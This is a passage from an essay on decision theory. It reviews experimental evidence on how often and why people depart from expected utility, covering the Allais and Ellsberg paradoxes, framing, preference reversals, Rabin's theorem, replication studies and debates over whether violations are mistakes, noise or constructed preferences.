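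The risk of triviality returns in a milder form. If a person may value each combination of chances however she likes, any complete and transitive ranking of gambles with known chances maximizes expected utility, including rankings that break the independence axiom. She could still violate the theory by ranking gambles in a circle, or by how she responds when she doesn't know the chances. But most gambles used in experiments state the probabilities, and for those, expected utility would rule out very little unless something limited which desires about chances a person may have.

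## How often and how far people depart from expected utility

An interpreter can use a person's ideal counterpart only if the person's actual preferences are fairly close to the counterpart's. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how close they are, mostly by asking people to choose between gambles with stated probabilities. Many people depart from expected utility in these experiments, often in the same direction, but the number varies a good deal with the gambles and the people choosing.

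### Gambles with stated probabilities

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave students and university staff pairs of hypothetical gambles and reported mainly the answers from Israel. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical family there took home about 3,000 pounds a month at the time.

Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory" (1979) reports a version of the Allais choices with modest prizes. Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% of them preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. Removing a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so this combination of preferences violates independence, and 61% of the respondents had it.

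Kahneman and Tversky also found the common-ratio effect. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances of winning were divided by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). But the second requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and so u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000).

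People depart from expected utility even when no option is certain, so the appeal of certainty cannot be the only cause. Of another 66 respondents, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. In both pairs, the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one, so someone who followed the theory would choose the same prize both times.

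### Gains, losses and descriptions

When Kahneman and Tversky replaced the gains with losses, most people's attitude to risk reversed. Most of a group of 95 people had preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of winning 4,000, but 92% of the group preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. With very small probabilities, the pattern was the opposite. Most respondents preferred a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, and most preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000.

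People can be cautious about gains and take risks over losses without violating expected utility, because a utility function can flatten as either gains or losses grow. They violate it when their choice between the same final outcomes depends on whether those outcomes are presented as gains or losses. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people that they had received 1,000 and could now have either another 500 or an even chance of another 1,000. They told 68 others that they had received 2,000 and must now either lose 500 or take an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same choice between ending up with 1,500 and having an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84% took the certain amount, while in the second 69% took the gamble.

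Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe a similar result with lives in place of money. They asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Of these people, 72% preferred a programme that would save 200 people to one with a one in three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 people read that 400 would die under the first programme, and only 22% chose it. This is a framing effect, in which describing the options differently changes the choice although the possible results are the same.

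Framing can even lead people to choose something plainly worse. In another of the 1984 problems, 150 people made two choices together:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the certain gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3% chose that combination. When Kahneman and Tversky showed a different group of 86 people the options already combined, all of them chose the better combination.

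People also rank options differently depending on whether they choose between them or price them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic demonstration in 1971. One of their bets offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two pay almost the same on average. People often chose the safer bet but named a higher selling price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported that the result persisted with real payments and careful controls, though they had suspected it would not.

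An interpreter who uses Ramsey's method needs to know when a person is indifferent between options, and he often finds out by asking her to put a price on them. Preference reversals show that he could get one ranking of her desires from her prices and the opposite ranking from her choices.

### Ellsberg's urns

In all these gambles the experimenter states the probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked what people do when they have to judge the probabilities themselves. One of his urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can bet on the colour of a ball drawn at random.

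| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for A and two thirds for D. If they prefer to bet on whichever outcome they think more likely, the first preference means they have a higher credence in red than in black, and the second means they have a higher credence in black or yellow than in red or yellow. Subtracting their credence in yellow from both sides of the second comparison gives a higher credence in black than in red, which contradicts the first.

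This contradiction requires only Savage's assumption that people would rather bet on the event they think is more likely. It does not depend on averaging utilities or on the utility of $100, since every bet offers the same prize. The choices violate his sure-thing principle because the yellow column is the same within each pair.

Ellsberg collected answers informally and did not claim to have run a controlled experiment. Savage himself gave answers that violated his own axioms. Many later experiments have found the same preference for known chances, but it has exceptions. In 1991 Chip Heath and Amos Tversky reported that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject often preferred betting on their own judgement about it to betting on a chance device with the same probability.

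### How well the results hold up

Kahneman and Tversky put each question to only 64 to 141 people. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, after converting the sums into current local money. They tested 13 predicted differences between pairs of questions and found 12 of them in the pooled data. Of the effects measured in individual countries, 77% were smaller than in 1979. The reversal between gains and losses was the least reliable, appearing in 73% of the tests, whereas every other type of effect appeared in all 19 countries.

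Ruggeri and colleagues also counted how many pairs of answers fitted each theory. About 44% fitted expected utility and 91% fitted prospect theory. This comparison favors prospect theory, because any choices that fit expected utility also fit some version of prospect theory. Each pair of questions allows four patterns of answers, and someone who tossed a coin for every answer would fit expected utility about half the time and prospect theory about three quarters of the time. It is more informative that 47% of the patterns fitted only prospect theory, since coin-tossing would produce about 25%.

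To find out whether questions other than the original ones would have given the same result, one has to compare experiments with different designs. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) applied the same method to 143 experimental designs with 14,909 observations. The table gives the share of designs in which the usual violation clearly outnumbered its opposite, the share in which neither clearly outnumbered the other, and the share in which the opposite violation was more common.

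| | Usual pattern | No systematic pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allais (81 designs) | 46.9% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Common ratio (143 designs) | 59.4% | 30.1% | 10.5% |

Some of the Allais experiments show how much the results depend on the design. In the next table, the reverse pattern means choosing the gamble when the alternative is certain, and the safer option when neither option is certain.

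| Experiment | Fits expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical millions, ordinary description (236 people) | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Hypothetical millions, described in three steps (212 people) | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Dutch students, hypothetical millions (70 people) | 64.3% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Dutch students, small real prizes (74 people) | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
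| Dutch public, hypothetical millions (401 people) | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Dutch public, small real prizes (524 people) | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Small real prizes, best and worst results about equally likely (155 people) | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The first two rows come from experiments by the economist John Conlisk, who gave two groups the same gambles but broke them into stages for one group. This cut the Allais pattern from 43.6% to 10.8%. Across the whole dataset, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that presenting each option as a single list of prizes and probabilities raises the Allais pattern by about 13 percentage points. The corresponding estimate for the common-ratio pattern is about 21 points.

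The last row calls the Allais pattern "fragile" because it depends on the probabilities used. In Allais's original gamble, the chance of the top prize is ten times the chance of getting nothing. When experimenters make the two chances about equal, the usual pattern often disappears or reverses. But people who show the reverse pattern violate expected utility just as much. In the experiment in the last row, more people violated the theory than in Conlisk's, and in the opposite direction. The pattern's fragility therefore counts against theories that predict a constant preference for certainty, but it does little to support expected utility. A figure of about 50% in the first column also does not mean that half the people follow the theory, since people choosing by coin toss would get the same score.

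If only 8% of students depart from expected utility when they play for small real prizes, an interpreter might reasonably treat them as close to their counterparts. But they might choose differently with larger sums, and in the common-ratio experiments that paid real money, the median top prize was only $34. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that larger real prizes make the common-ratio pattern less frequent, but the estimate is no longer statistically significant once they allow for similarities among experiments in the same country. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024) found that departures from expected utility in the Allais choices became more common as the stakes increased. So, at least for the Allais choices, we should not assume that people come closer to expected utility when more is at stake.

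Another way to avoid depending on a few famous gambles is to test thousands. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues published an experiment in which participants recruited online chose between gambles from roughly ten thousand pairs. They used machine learning to find the best version of each of several theories, letting the data determine the shapes of the utility and weighting functions. Prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility, but with enough data both were less accurate than models in which people treat prizes and probabilities differently from one pair of gambles to another. One successful model switched between two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities.

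This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer a stable utility function u from choices, but there are reasons to interpret it cautiously. In 2024 Thomas and colleagues showed that models trained on Peterson's data did not transfer well to an earlier laboratory dataset, and traced much of the difference to noisier choices by the online participants. In 2025 Ori Plonsky and colleagues reported that a hybrid of machine learning and a psychological model predicted choices in several such datasets very accurately. The models in these studies mostly predict what share of people will choose each gamble, which a theory can do well without describing any particular person's beliefs and desires.

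### Differences between people

Majority patterns can also mislead because different people may make up the majority for each one. Ruggeri and colleagues counted how many of the 13 patterns that fit only prospect theory each person showed. The most common number was five, and few people showed all 13.

In a 2010 paper, Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper analyzed two experiments in Switzerland and one in China, all with real gains and losses. They used a statistical model that sorts people into groups while estimating how each group behaves. In all three experiments, about 80% of the subjects weighted probabilities non-linearly, as in prospect theory, although the strength of the effect varied. The rest weighted them almost linearly and behaved much as if they were maximizing the average amount of money. The model assigned nearly everyone to one group with little ambiguity, and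 a single probability-weighting curve for everyone would have described neither group well.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, set a stricter test. They asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from each of 15 sets of lotteries five times, without feedback. Participants could also put off a choice at a small expected cost, so they didn't have to choose when they had no preference. In the last round, 40% made choices that fitted expected utility exactly, nearly twice the share in the first. About a fifth fitted it across all 75 decisions, allowing for indifference between some lotteries. People who became consistent during the experiment did better on tests of cognitive ability than those who did not.

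This fifth and Bruhin's 20% are not necessarily the same group, because the tests differ. Bruhin and colleagues estimated how people weight probabilities, allowing for errors, while Dohmen and Gerasimou tested whether any expected utility maximizer could have made exactly these choices.

Dohmen and Gerasimou also tested whether people had any consistent ranking of the lotteries, even one that violated expected utility. In the last round 57.5% did. This group includes the 40% who fit expected utility, since maximizing expected utility requires a consistent ranking. The other 17.5% ranked the lotteries consistently but in a way that expected utility does not allow. A revised norm that still requires a complete and transitive ranking could fit at most those 17.5% as well. For the remaining 42.5%, a proponent of the new norm has to allow for lapses or indifference, just as a defender of expected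 utility does.

### Rabin's theorem

Laboratory violations of expected utility can matter for a person's life even if they seem small. Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, shows that an interpreter can go badly wrong by explaining caution like Bob's as the result of each extra dollar mattering less to him.

Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. Her refusal is not obviously odd. Rabin showed that if she maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth, and each extra dollar is worth no more to her than the one before, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars.

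One can see why by taking the utility of the last $100 she owns as the unit. She refuses the bet, so the next $110 must be worth at most 1 to her. Now imagine that she has that $110. She would still refuse the bet, so another $110 must be worth no more than the $100 she would lose. That $100 is the top part of the $110 she has just gained, so it is worth at most 10/11 of it. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 of the previous one. However much she wins, therefore:

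utility of the gain ≤ 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 11

Losses grow in the other direction. The last $200 she owns is worth at least 2, because the lower $100 is worth at least as much as the upper. If she were $200 poorer she would still refuse the bet, so the next $100 she could lose must be worth at least as much as the $110 she could win. Each dollar of that $110 is worth on average at least as much as a dollar of her original last $100, so the $110 is worth at least 1.1. The next $200 of losses therefore costs her at least 2.2, and each further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the one before. Losing $1,000 takes five such steps:

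utility of the loss ≥ 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2

Since 12.2 is more than 11, no prize could make the bet worth taking.

Rabin also gave examples in which someone refuses the small bet only below a certain level of wealth, since a sceptic might doubt that anyone would refuse it at every level. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 as long as she had less than $350,000. If she has $340,000, she must then refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. The only assumption needed about her utility above $350,000 is that extra dollars do not become more valuable.

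Hardly anyone has desires like these, so the interpreter has made a mistake. According to Kahneman and Tversky (1984), the mistake is to describe the outcomes as levels of wealth, because people normally think of small bets in terms of gains and losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) later version of prospect theory, losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, so a person could refuse to risk $100 for $110 and still care about large fortunes. An interpreter could adopt this part of prospect theory and still weight utilities by probability. But he would then attribute to that person a desire that depends on where she starts, as in the choices between the same final sums of 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000.

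### What each pattern puts in doubt

These departures affect different parts of the inference from choices to beliefs and desires. An interpreter relies on a rule for combining credence and utility, on the person having a single credence function, and on her wanting roughly the same things when she faces the same options again.

| Pattern | What it puts in doubt | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Allais and common-ratio choices | the rule of combination | People know the probabilities, and no utilities for the sums fit |
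| Caution about small bets (Rabin) | the rule, or a stable desire for wealth | The utilities that fit small bets give absurd answers about large ones |
| Ellsberg's urns | a single credence function | No credences fit, whatever the prize is worth |
| Gains turning into losses, and framing | the stability of desire | A new description reverses the choice between the same results |
| Choosing and pricing | the stability of desire | Two ways of asking give opposite rankings |

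The classification depends partly on how we describe the outcomes. If a win at unknown odds counts as a different and less welcome outcome than a win at known odds, Ellsberg's urns could move from the third row to the last two, because the bettor would then have ordinary credences and an additional desire. But this redescription too would need independent evidence.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility changes only how utilities and probabilities are combined. When two bets offer the same prize, it still favours the one the person thinks is more likely to win. It therefore cannot fit the choices from Ellsberg's urn if the person has a single credence function. It doesn't explain framing or preference reversals either, because it gives each gamble one value regardless of how someone describes it or asks about it. Someone who adopts it as a norm would have to count those departures as lapses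 or add to the theory.

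## Whether the departures are preferences, mistakes or noise

Neth stipulates that Bob offers only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads because he is cautious. An interpreter who knew only the price would have to find out why it was so low. Bob might dislike gambling and stand by his price however long he thinks about it, or he might have made a mistake and would raise his price once someone explained it. He might name a different price each time he is asked, and this one happened to be low. He might also find the bet hard to value, or have had no view about its value until someone asked.

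An accurate description of Bob's mind includes his caution if it is a considered attitude and omits it if it is a slip. The cause of the departures therefore matters for both of Buchak's routes, since both start by inferring what people believe and want.

| Cause of the departures | Descriptive route | Revised-norm route |
|---|---|---|
| Considered preference | The extracted attitudes are real, but the theorist must tell people that an attitude they stand by is leading them astray | The attitude belongs in the norm, which is the best case for this route |
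| Mistake | The theory of behaviour must separate slips from desires, and people should welcome advice to maximize expected utility | The new norm would count slips as rational |
| Noise | Expected utility plus random error is enough to extract beliefs and desires | There is no reason to change the norm |
| Difficulty of evaluation | Decision weights reflect trouble with the problem, so the theorist must not read them as desires | The risk function would measure the same trouble |
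| No stable attitude | There is nothing to extract | There are no settled desires for the norm to work with |

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) quotes a 2010 passage in which the economist Itzhak Gilboa describes a choice much like Buchak's. When experiments contradict the classical theory, theorists can bring the theory closer to what people do, or preach it and try to bring people closer to the theory. Gilboa also proposed showing people how their choices violate the theory and seeing whether they want to change them. If they do, that might not make the theory a correct norm, but it would be evidence about whether their first choices reflected their preferences.

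### Second thoughts about the Allais choices

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais put some of his problems to Savage, whose answers violated his own theory. Savage explained in his 1954 book how he had reconsidered. He pictured each gamble as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and noticed that within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. His choice in both pairs therefore depended on whether he preferred the smaller prize on all eleven remaining tickets or the larger prize on ten of them. He preferred the smaller prize, so he kept his choice of the certain prize and reversed the other one, writing that he had "corrected an error".

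An interpreter learns from Savage's change of mind which of the two nearest consistent sets of preferences belongs to his ideal counterpart, which his original choices could not show. In terms of the gambles described earlier, he moved from L₁ to L₂, which puts u($5M) below 1.1. But Savage had a theory to defend, and other people might not react as he did.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed each of 29 people an argument against the choices they had just made, then asked them to choose again. The Allais pattern remained the most common. The gambles were hypothetical, though, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

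Economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Anyone who had violated independence read an argument for Savage's position, and everyone else read an argument for Allais's. The overall rate of violations was about 41% both before and after reading. The Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common before reading, but afterwards 50 people showed the Allais pattern and 11 showed the reverse.

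Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of people as Allais's did, although the Osnabrück economists concluded that Allais's was more persuasive. They based this on 31 people moving from respecting independence to the Allais pattern and only 16 moving the other way, but many more people could have made the first move. Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 people who read it, or 36%. The published counts imply that at most 42 people began with the Allais pattern, so Savage's argument persuaded at least 38% of them.

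Everyone in the experiment read an argument, so we can't tell how many would have changed their answers without one. The clearest evidence of a considered preference comes from the 17 people (12%) who kept the Allais pattern after reading the case against it. The 31 people persuaded by Allais's argument may now have a considered preference, but an interpreter could not have found it in their first choices.

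### Rules people want to follow

People may also change an answer only because an economist has told them it is wrong. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by letting people choose the rules themselves. They call a choice that violates an axiom a mistake if the person would not have made it had she known about the violation.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first showed 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six axioms drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown gambles. For each axiom, a subject could have her choices follow the rule or choose for herself. Under transitivity, for example, someone who picked A over B and B over C would automatically receive A rather than C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would give the same person C, to check that subjects were not accepting every rule. Subjects accepted the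 real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time.

Subjects then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. They violated the axioms they had adopted 30% of the time and the ones they had not adopted 24% of the time, so wanting to follow an axiom did not help them follow it. Finally, subjects saw every conflict between their choices and the axioms they had adopted, and could change the choices, drop the axiom or leave things as they were.

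Across the six axioms, when people's choices conflicted with an axiom, they changed the choices in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this as evidence that violations are often mistakes. Their evidence is weaker for independence, the axiom that matters most here. They tested independence again online with 500 people.

| Rule violated (number of conflicts) | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
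|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory (468) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory (96) | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory (29) | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the remaining cases, people made changes that did not remove the conflict, or changed both the rule and the choices.

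The last two rows are almost identical. Under the opposite of independence, adding the same component to two gambles should reverse your preference between them. Nobody has proposed this as a principle of rationality, but the online participants who had adopted it changed their choices to fit it about as often as others did to fit independence. Some of them may just have been following whatever rule they had ticked.

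The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped it in 30%. If violating independence were a careless slip, one would expect more reflective people to correct it more often, but Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation is hard to interpret.

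Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time and accounted for each person having given several answers. They found that people corrected their choices more often for the real axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second axiom, someone who picks a gamble from a set of three should also pick it from a set of two. Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for this axiom with 451 new participants. They found no clear difference for the other four axioms, although Nielsen and Rehbeck had recorded fewer than ten violations of the opposite rule for two of them.

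A supporter of the revised-norm route could welcome this. Any norm that gives each gamble a single value and recommends the gamble with the highest value satisfies both of the axioms whose violations people correct. Risk-weighted expected utility is such a norm, and the axiom it gives up is one whose violations people don't correct.

But risk-weighted expected utility also obeys stochastic dominance, which says that you should prefer a gamble that gives you a better chance of reaching every level of prize. In the laboratory, 90% of people adopted this rule, and when their choices broke it, they left 49% of the conflicts unresolved. Hardly any theorist would defend those choices, so someone who leaves a violation alone doesn't necessarily endorse it. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complex axioms even when shown them. People may also get tired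 of revising their answers.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried that the absurd rules had made the real ones look good by comparison. The 237 people in their main analysis, all in Bonn, saw only four sensible axioms and later reviewed all the relevant choices, including those that did not conflict with a rule. This time 83% wanted to follow dominance and 68% transitivity, but only 40% wanted to follow branch independence, the part of independence that the Allais choices violate. Under this axiom, if two gambles offer the same payoff with the same probability, replacing that payoff with another in both gambles should not change which gamble you prefer.

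Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and correcting her choices, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. About a quarter of the cases fell clearly into one group or the other, and 70% of these were intentional. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence taken alone.

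The 70% may overstate the share of violations that were intentional. A violation counted as a mistake only if the person changed something, but it could count as intentional if she turned down the rule at the start and then changed nothing. Some people may turn down a rule because they like to choose for themselves. Herweg and colleagues also picked gambles in which someone might have a reason to violate the axiom, such as avoiding regret. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for branch independence, people corrected 55% of the violations and never dropped the rule, which suggests that many violations are mistakes, but there were only 22 violations.

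These experiments do not support a single diagnosis for everyone. Some people correct themselves as Savage did, and for them the preferences of the most similar expected utility maximizer are a reasonable guide to what they want. Others read the argument against their choices, understand it as far as anyone can tell, and keep their choices. An interpreter who sees only people's initial choices cannot tell the two groups apart.

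### Random variation

People often choose differently when they face the same gambles twice. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual common-ratio experiment doesn't allow us to treat this as harmless by assuming that random errors produce as many violations in one direction as in the other.

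Consider again the choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and the choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Suppose that everyone maximizes expected utility, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.85 for 3,000 and 1 for 4,000. The smaller prize is the better choice in both pairs, but by different margins:

First pair: 0.85 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.05

Second pair: 0.25 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.0125

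Now suppose each comparison has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The margin is one standard deviation in the first pair but only a quarter of one in the second, so people will choose the smaller prize 84% of the time in the first pair and 60% of the time in the second. If the errors are independent, about 34% of people will show the usual violation and about 10% its reverse. An experimenter would conclude that people systematically prefer certainty, although they all maximize expected utility apart from random error.

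In this example, noise can lower the share of people choosing the smaller prize in the second pair towards 50%, but not below it. Only 35% of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents chose that prize, so noise of this kind does not fully explain their result.

McGranaghan and colleagues propose asking people for valuations instead of choices. In this example, a person would say what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what sum would make a 25% chance of getting it as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. If she maximizes expected utility, the two sums should be the same. Errors will make her answers vary, but if they are as likely to be too high as too low, neither sum will be systematically higher than the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

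Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests are themselves biased and have little predictive power under standard expected utility assumptions. A bias could arise if a person's errors affect her utilities and each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. An upward error then changes the sum she names by more than an equal downward error, so the errors in dollars do not cancel out even if the errors in utility do. The errors in dollars are also larger, relative to what is at stake, in the pair with low probabilities.

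Even if the valuations are sound, a group that shows no systematic preference may include people who depart from expected utility in opposite directions. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2024), the same researchers used valuations over a much wider range of gambles. They found that departures from expected utility varied systematically with the prizes and probabilities and differed a good deal between people. Noise also poorly explains why some of Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects violated expected utility but ranked the lotteries consistently.

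An interpreter can allow for noise by asking more than once. If Bob's prices over many days average about 50 cents, the 10 cents was an accident, and Ramsey's formula will work when applied to the average. If his prices stay around 10 cents, the low price needs another explanation.

### Lotteries without risk

Bob might name the same low price every day because he always misjudges the gamble in the same way. Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tested this idea by taking the risk out of lotteries. His 673 participants saw sets of 100 boxes containing various sums of money. In a lottery, a participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In what Oprea calls the lottery's mirror, she received the average of all 100 boxes for certain. The blog Data Colada gives the example of a 10% chance of $25, whose mirror is 10% of $25, or $2.50.

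A mirror carries no risk, so one that pays 10% of $25 is worth $2.50 whatever a person's tastes. Yet participants misvalued mirrors in the ways that prospect theory describes for lotteries. They overvalued mirrors of lotteries with a small chance of winning, undervalued mirrors of lotteries with a large chance, and showed apparent loss aversion where they could not lose anything. The effects were often as strong as in lotteries, and people who showed them most strongly for mirrors tended to show them most strongly for lotteries too. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something with many parts.

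Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, reply that many participants did not understand the task. Three quarters got at least one comprehension question wrong, and this group chose plainly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as people in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no errors, typical valuations of mirrors no longer followed prospect theory and were very different from valuations of lotteries.

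Confusion alone can produce the pattern because of how the experiment recorded valuations. Participants worked down a list of sums and marked where they would switch from one option to the other. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25. Three people in ten pick a row at random, averaging $12.50, and the rest answer correctly.

| Mirror | Correct value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
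| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $5.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $19.50 | $22.50 |

The averages look like prospect theory, although no one in the example misjudges anything systematically.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that his result disappears only if one both removes everyone who made any error in training and looks at the median. Among people who made no errors, the average valuations of mirrors still follow prospect theory, and statistical tests that don't rely on averages show the same pattern. He thinks the median is a poor summary of these data. In the table, too, the median would hide that 30% of people had gone wrong. But the table also shows that the average can follow prospect theory when a minority are answering at random, so his reply does not establish that people who understand the task systematically misvalue mirrors.

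The lotteries matter more than the mirrors for interpreting people. If people who value mirrors correctly still show the familiar pattern with real risks, then difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain it. Banki and colleagues' comparison suggests that they do, at least for the typical person in the quarter who passed. Other critics accept Oprea's result but dispute the inference from it. They point out that researchers have known for decades that people treat some riskless quantities in similarly irrational ways, and that finding a pattern in riskless choices does not show that it is absent from risky ones.

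Oprea does not claim to have refuted prospect theory. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he says that it has always been a descriptive theory and that researchers have long been unclear about what exactly it describes. Someone who only wants to predict choices can leave that question open, but a theorist on the descriptive route has to decide which parts of the fitted theory to treat as the person's real attitudes. If Oprea is right, she should keep the utilities, treat much of the probability weighting as error, and advise the person to weight outcomes by their probabilities. That suits her, since she wanted to keep expected utility as the norm, but it is worse for someone who takes a risk function from the same choices and builds it into a norm.

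The interpreter can also test Bob with a mirror, by offering him half of a dollar for certain, described in the same roundabout way as the coin toss. If Bob offers 10 cents for the mirror too, his price for the coin toss is little evidence of his attitude to risk. If he offers 50 cents for the mirror and still only 10 for the coin toss, he evidently minds the risk.

Another way to detect difficulty is to ask people. In a 2023 paper, the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber had people value lotteries and then say how certain they were that each value was right for them. They call this reported doubt "cognitive uncertainty". The more uncertain people were, the less their valuations changed with the probability of winning, so they overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones. When Enke and Graeber made the problems harder, people became less certain and the pattern grew stronger.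 One explanation is that unsure people stay close to a middling answer. In data from about a million decisions across 11,000 choice problems, complexity also made choices much noisier and could make people look risk-averse when they were not.

An interpreter could use this by giving more weight to choices that a person is sure about. If Bob is certain that the coin toss is worth 10 cents to him, difficulty becomes a less plausible explanation. But certainty is only a guide, because people can be confidently wrong, and we can't tell from a person's doubt what the right answer would have been, or even whether there is one. Someone who can't say what a gamble is worth to her may be struggling to work out her preference, or she may not have one.

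### Preferences made up on the spot

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that students often chose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. They say that this violates every model of risky decisions, and explain it by how people process the information. Someone who has to name a price starts with the amount she could win and adjusts it for the other features of the bet. If she adjusts too little, the bet with the larger prize gets the higher price. Someone choosing between two bets doesn't need to start there, and may give more weight to the chance of winning.

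Slovic and others later developed this into the general claim that people often have no ready-made preference among unfamiliar options and construct one when asked. Different questions lead them to construct different preferences. Such construction is different from noise. If a person's answers vary around a settled preference, asking her the same question many times will reveal it. But if she constructs her preferences, asking her repeatedly to price the options could give one steady ranking, and asking her repeatedly to choose between them could give another.

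The claim threatens both routes equally, because neither a descriptive theorist nor someone who revises the norm of rationality would have reason to trust a person's choices more than the prices she states as a guide to her real desires. Appealing to her ideal counterpart fails too, since one consistent set of preferences may be closest to her prices and a different one to her choices. Buchak's suggestion that such a person is of two minds would imply that everyone has a separate mind for each way of asking about their preferences.

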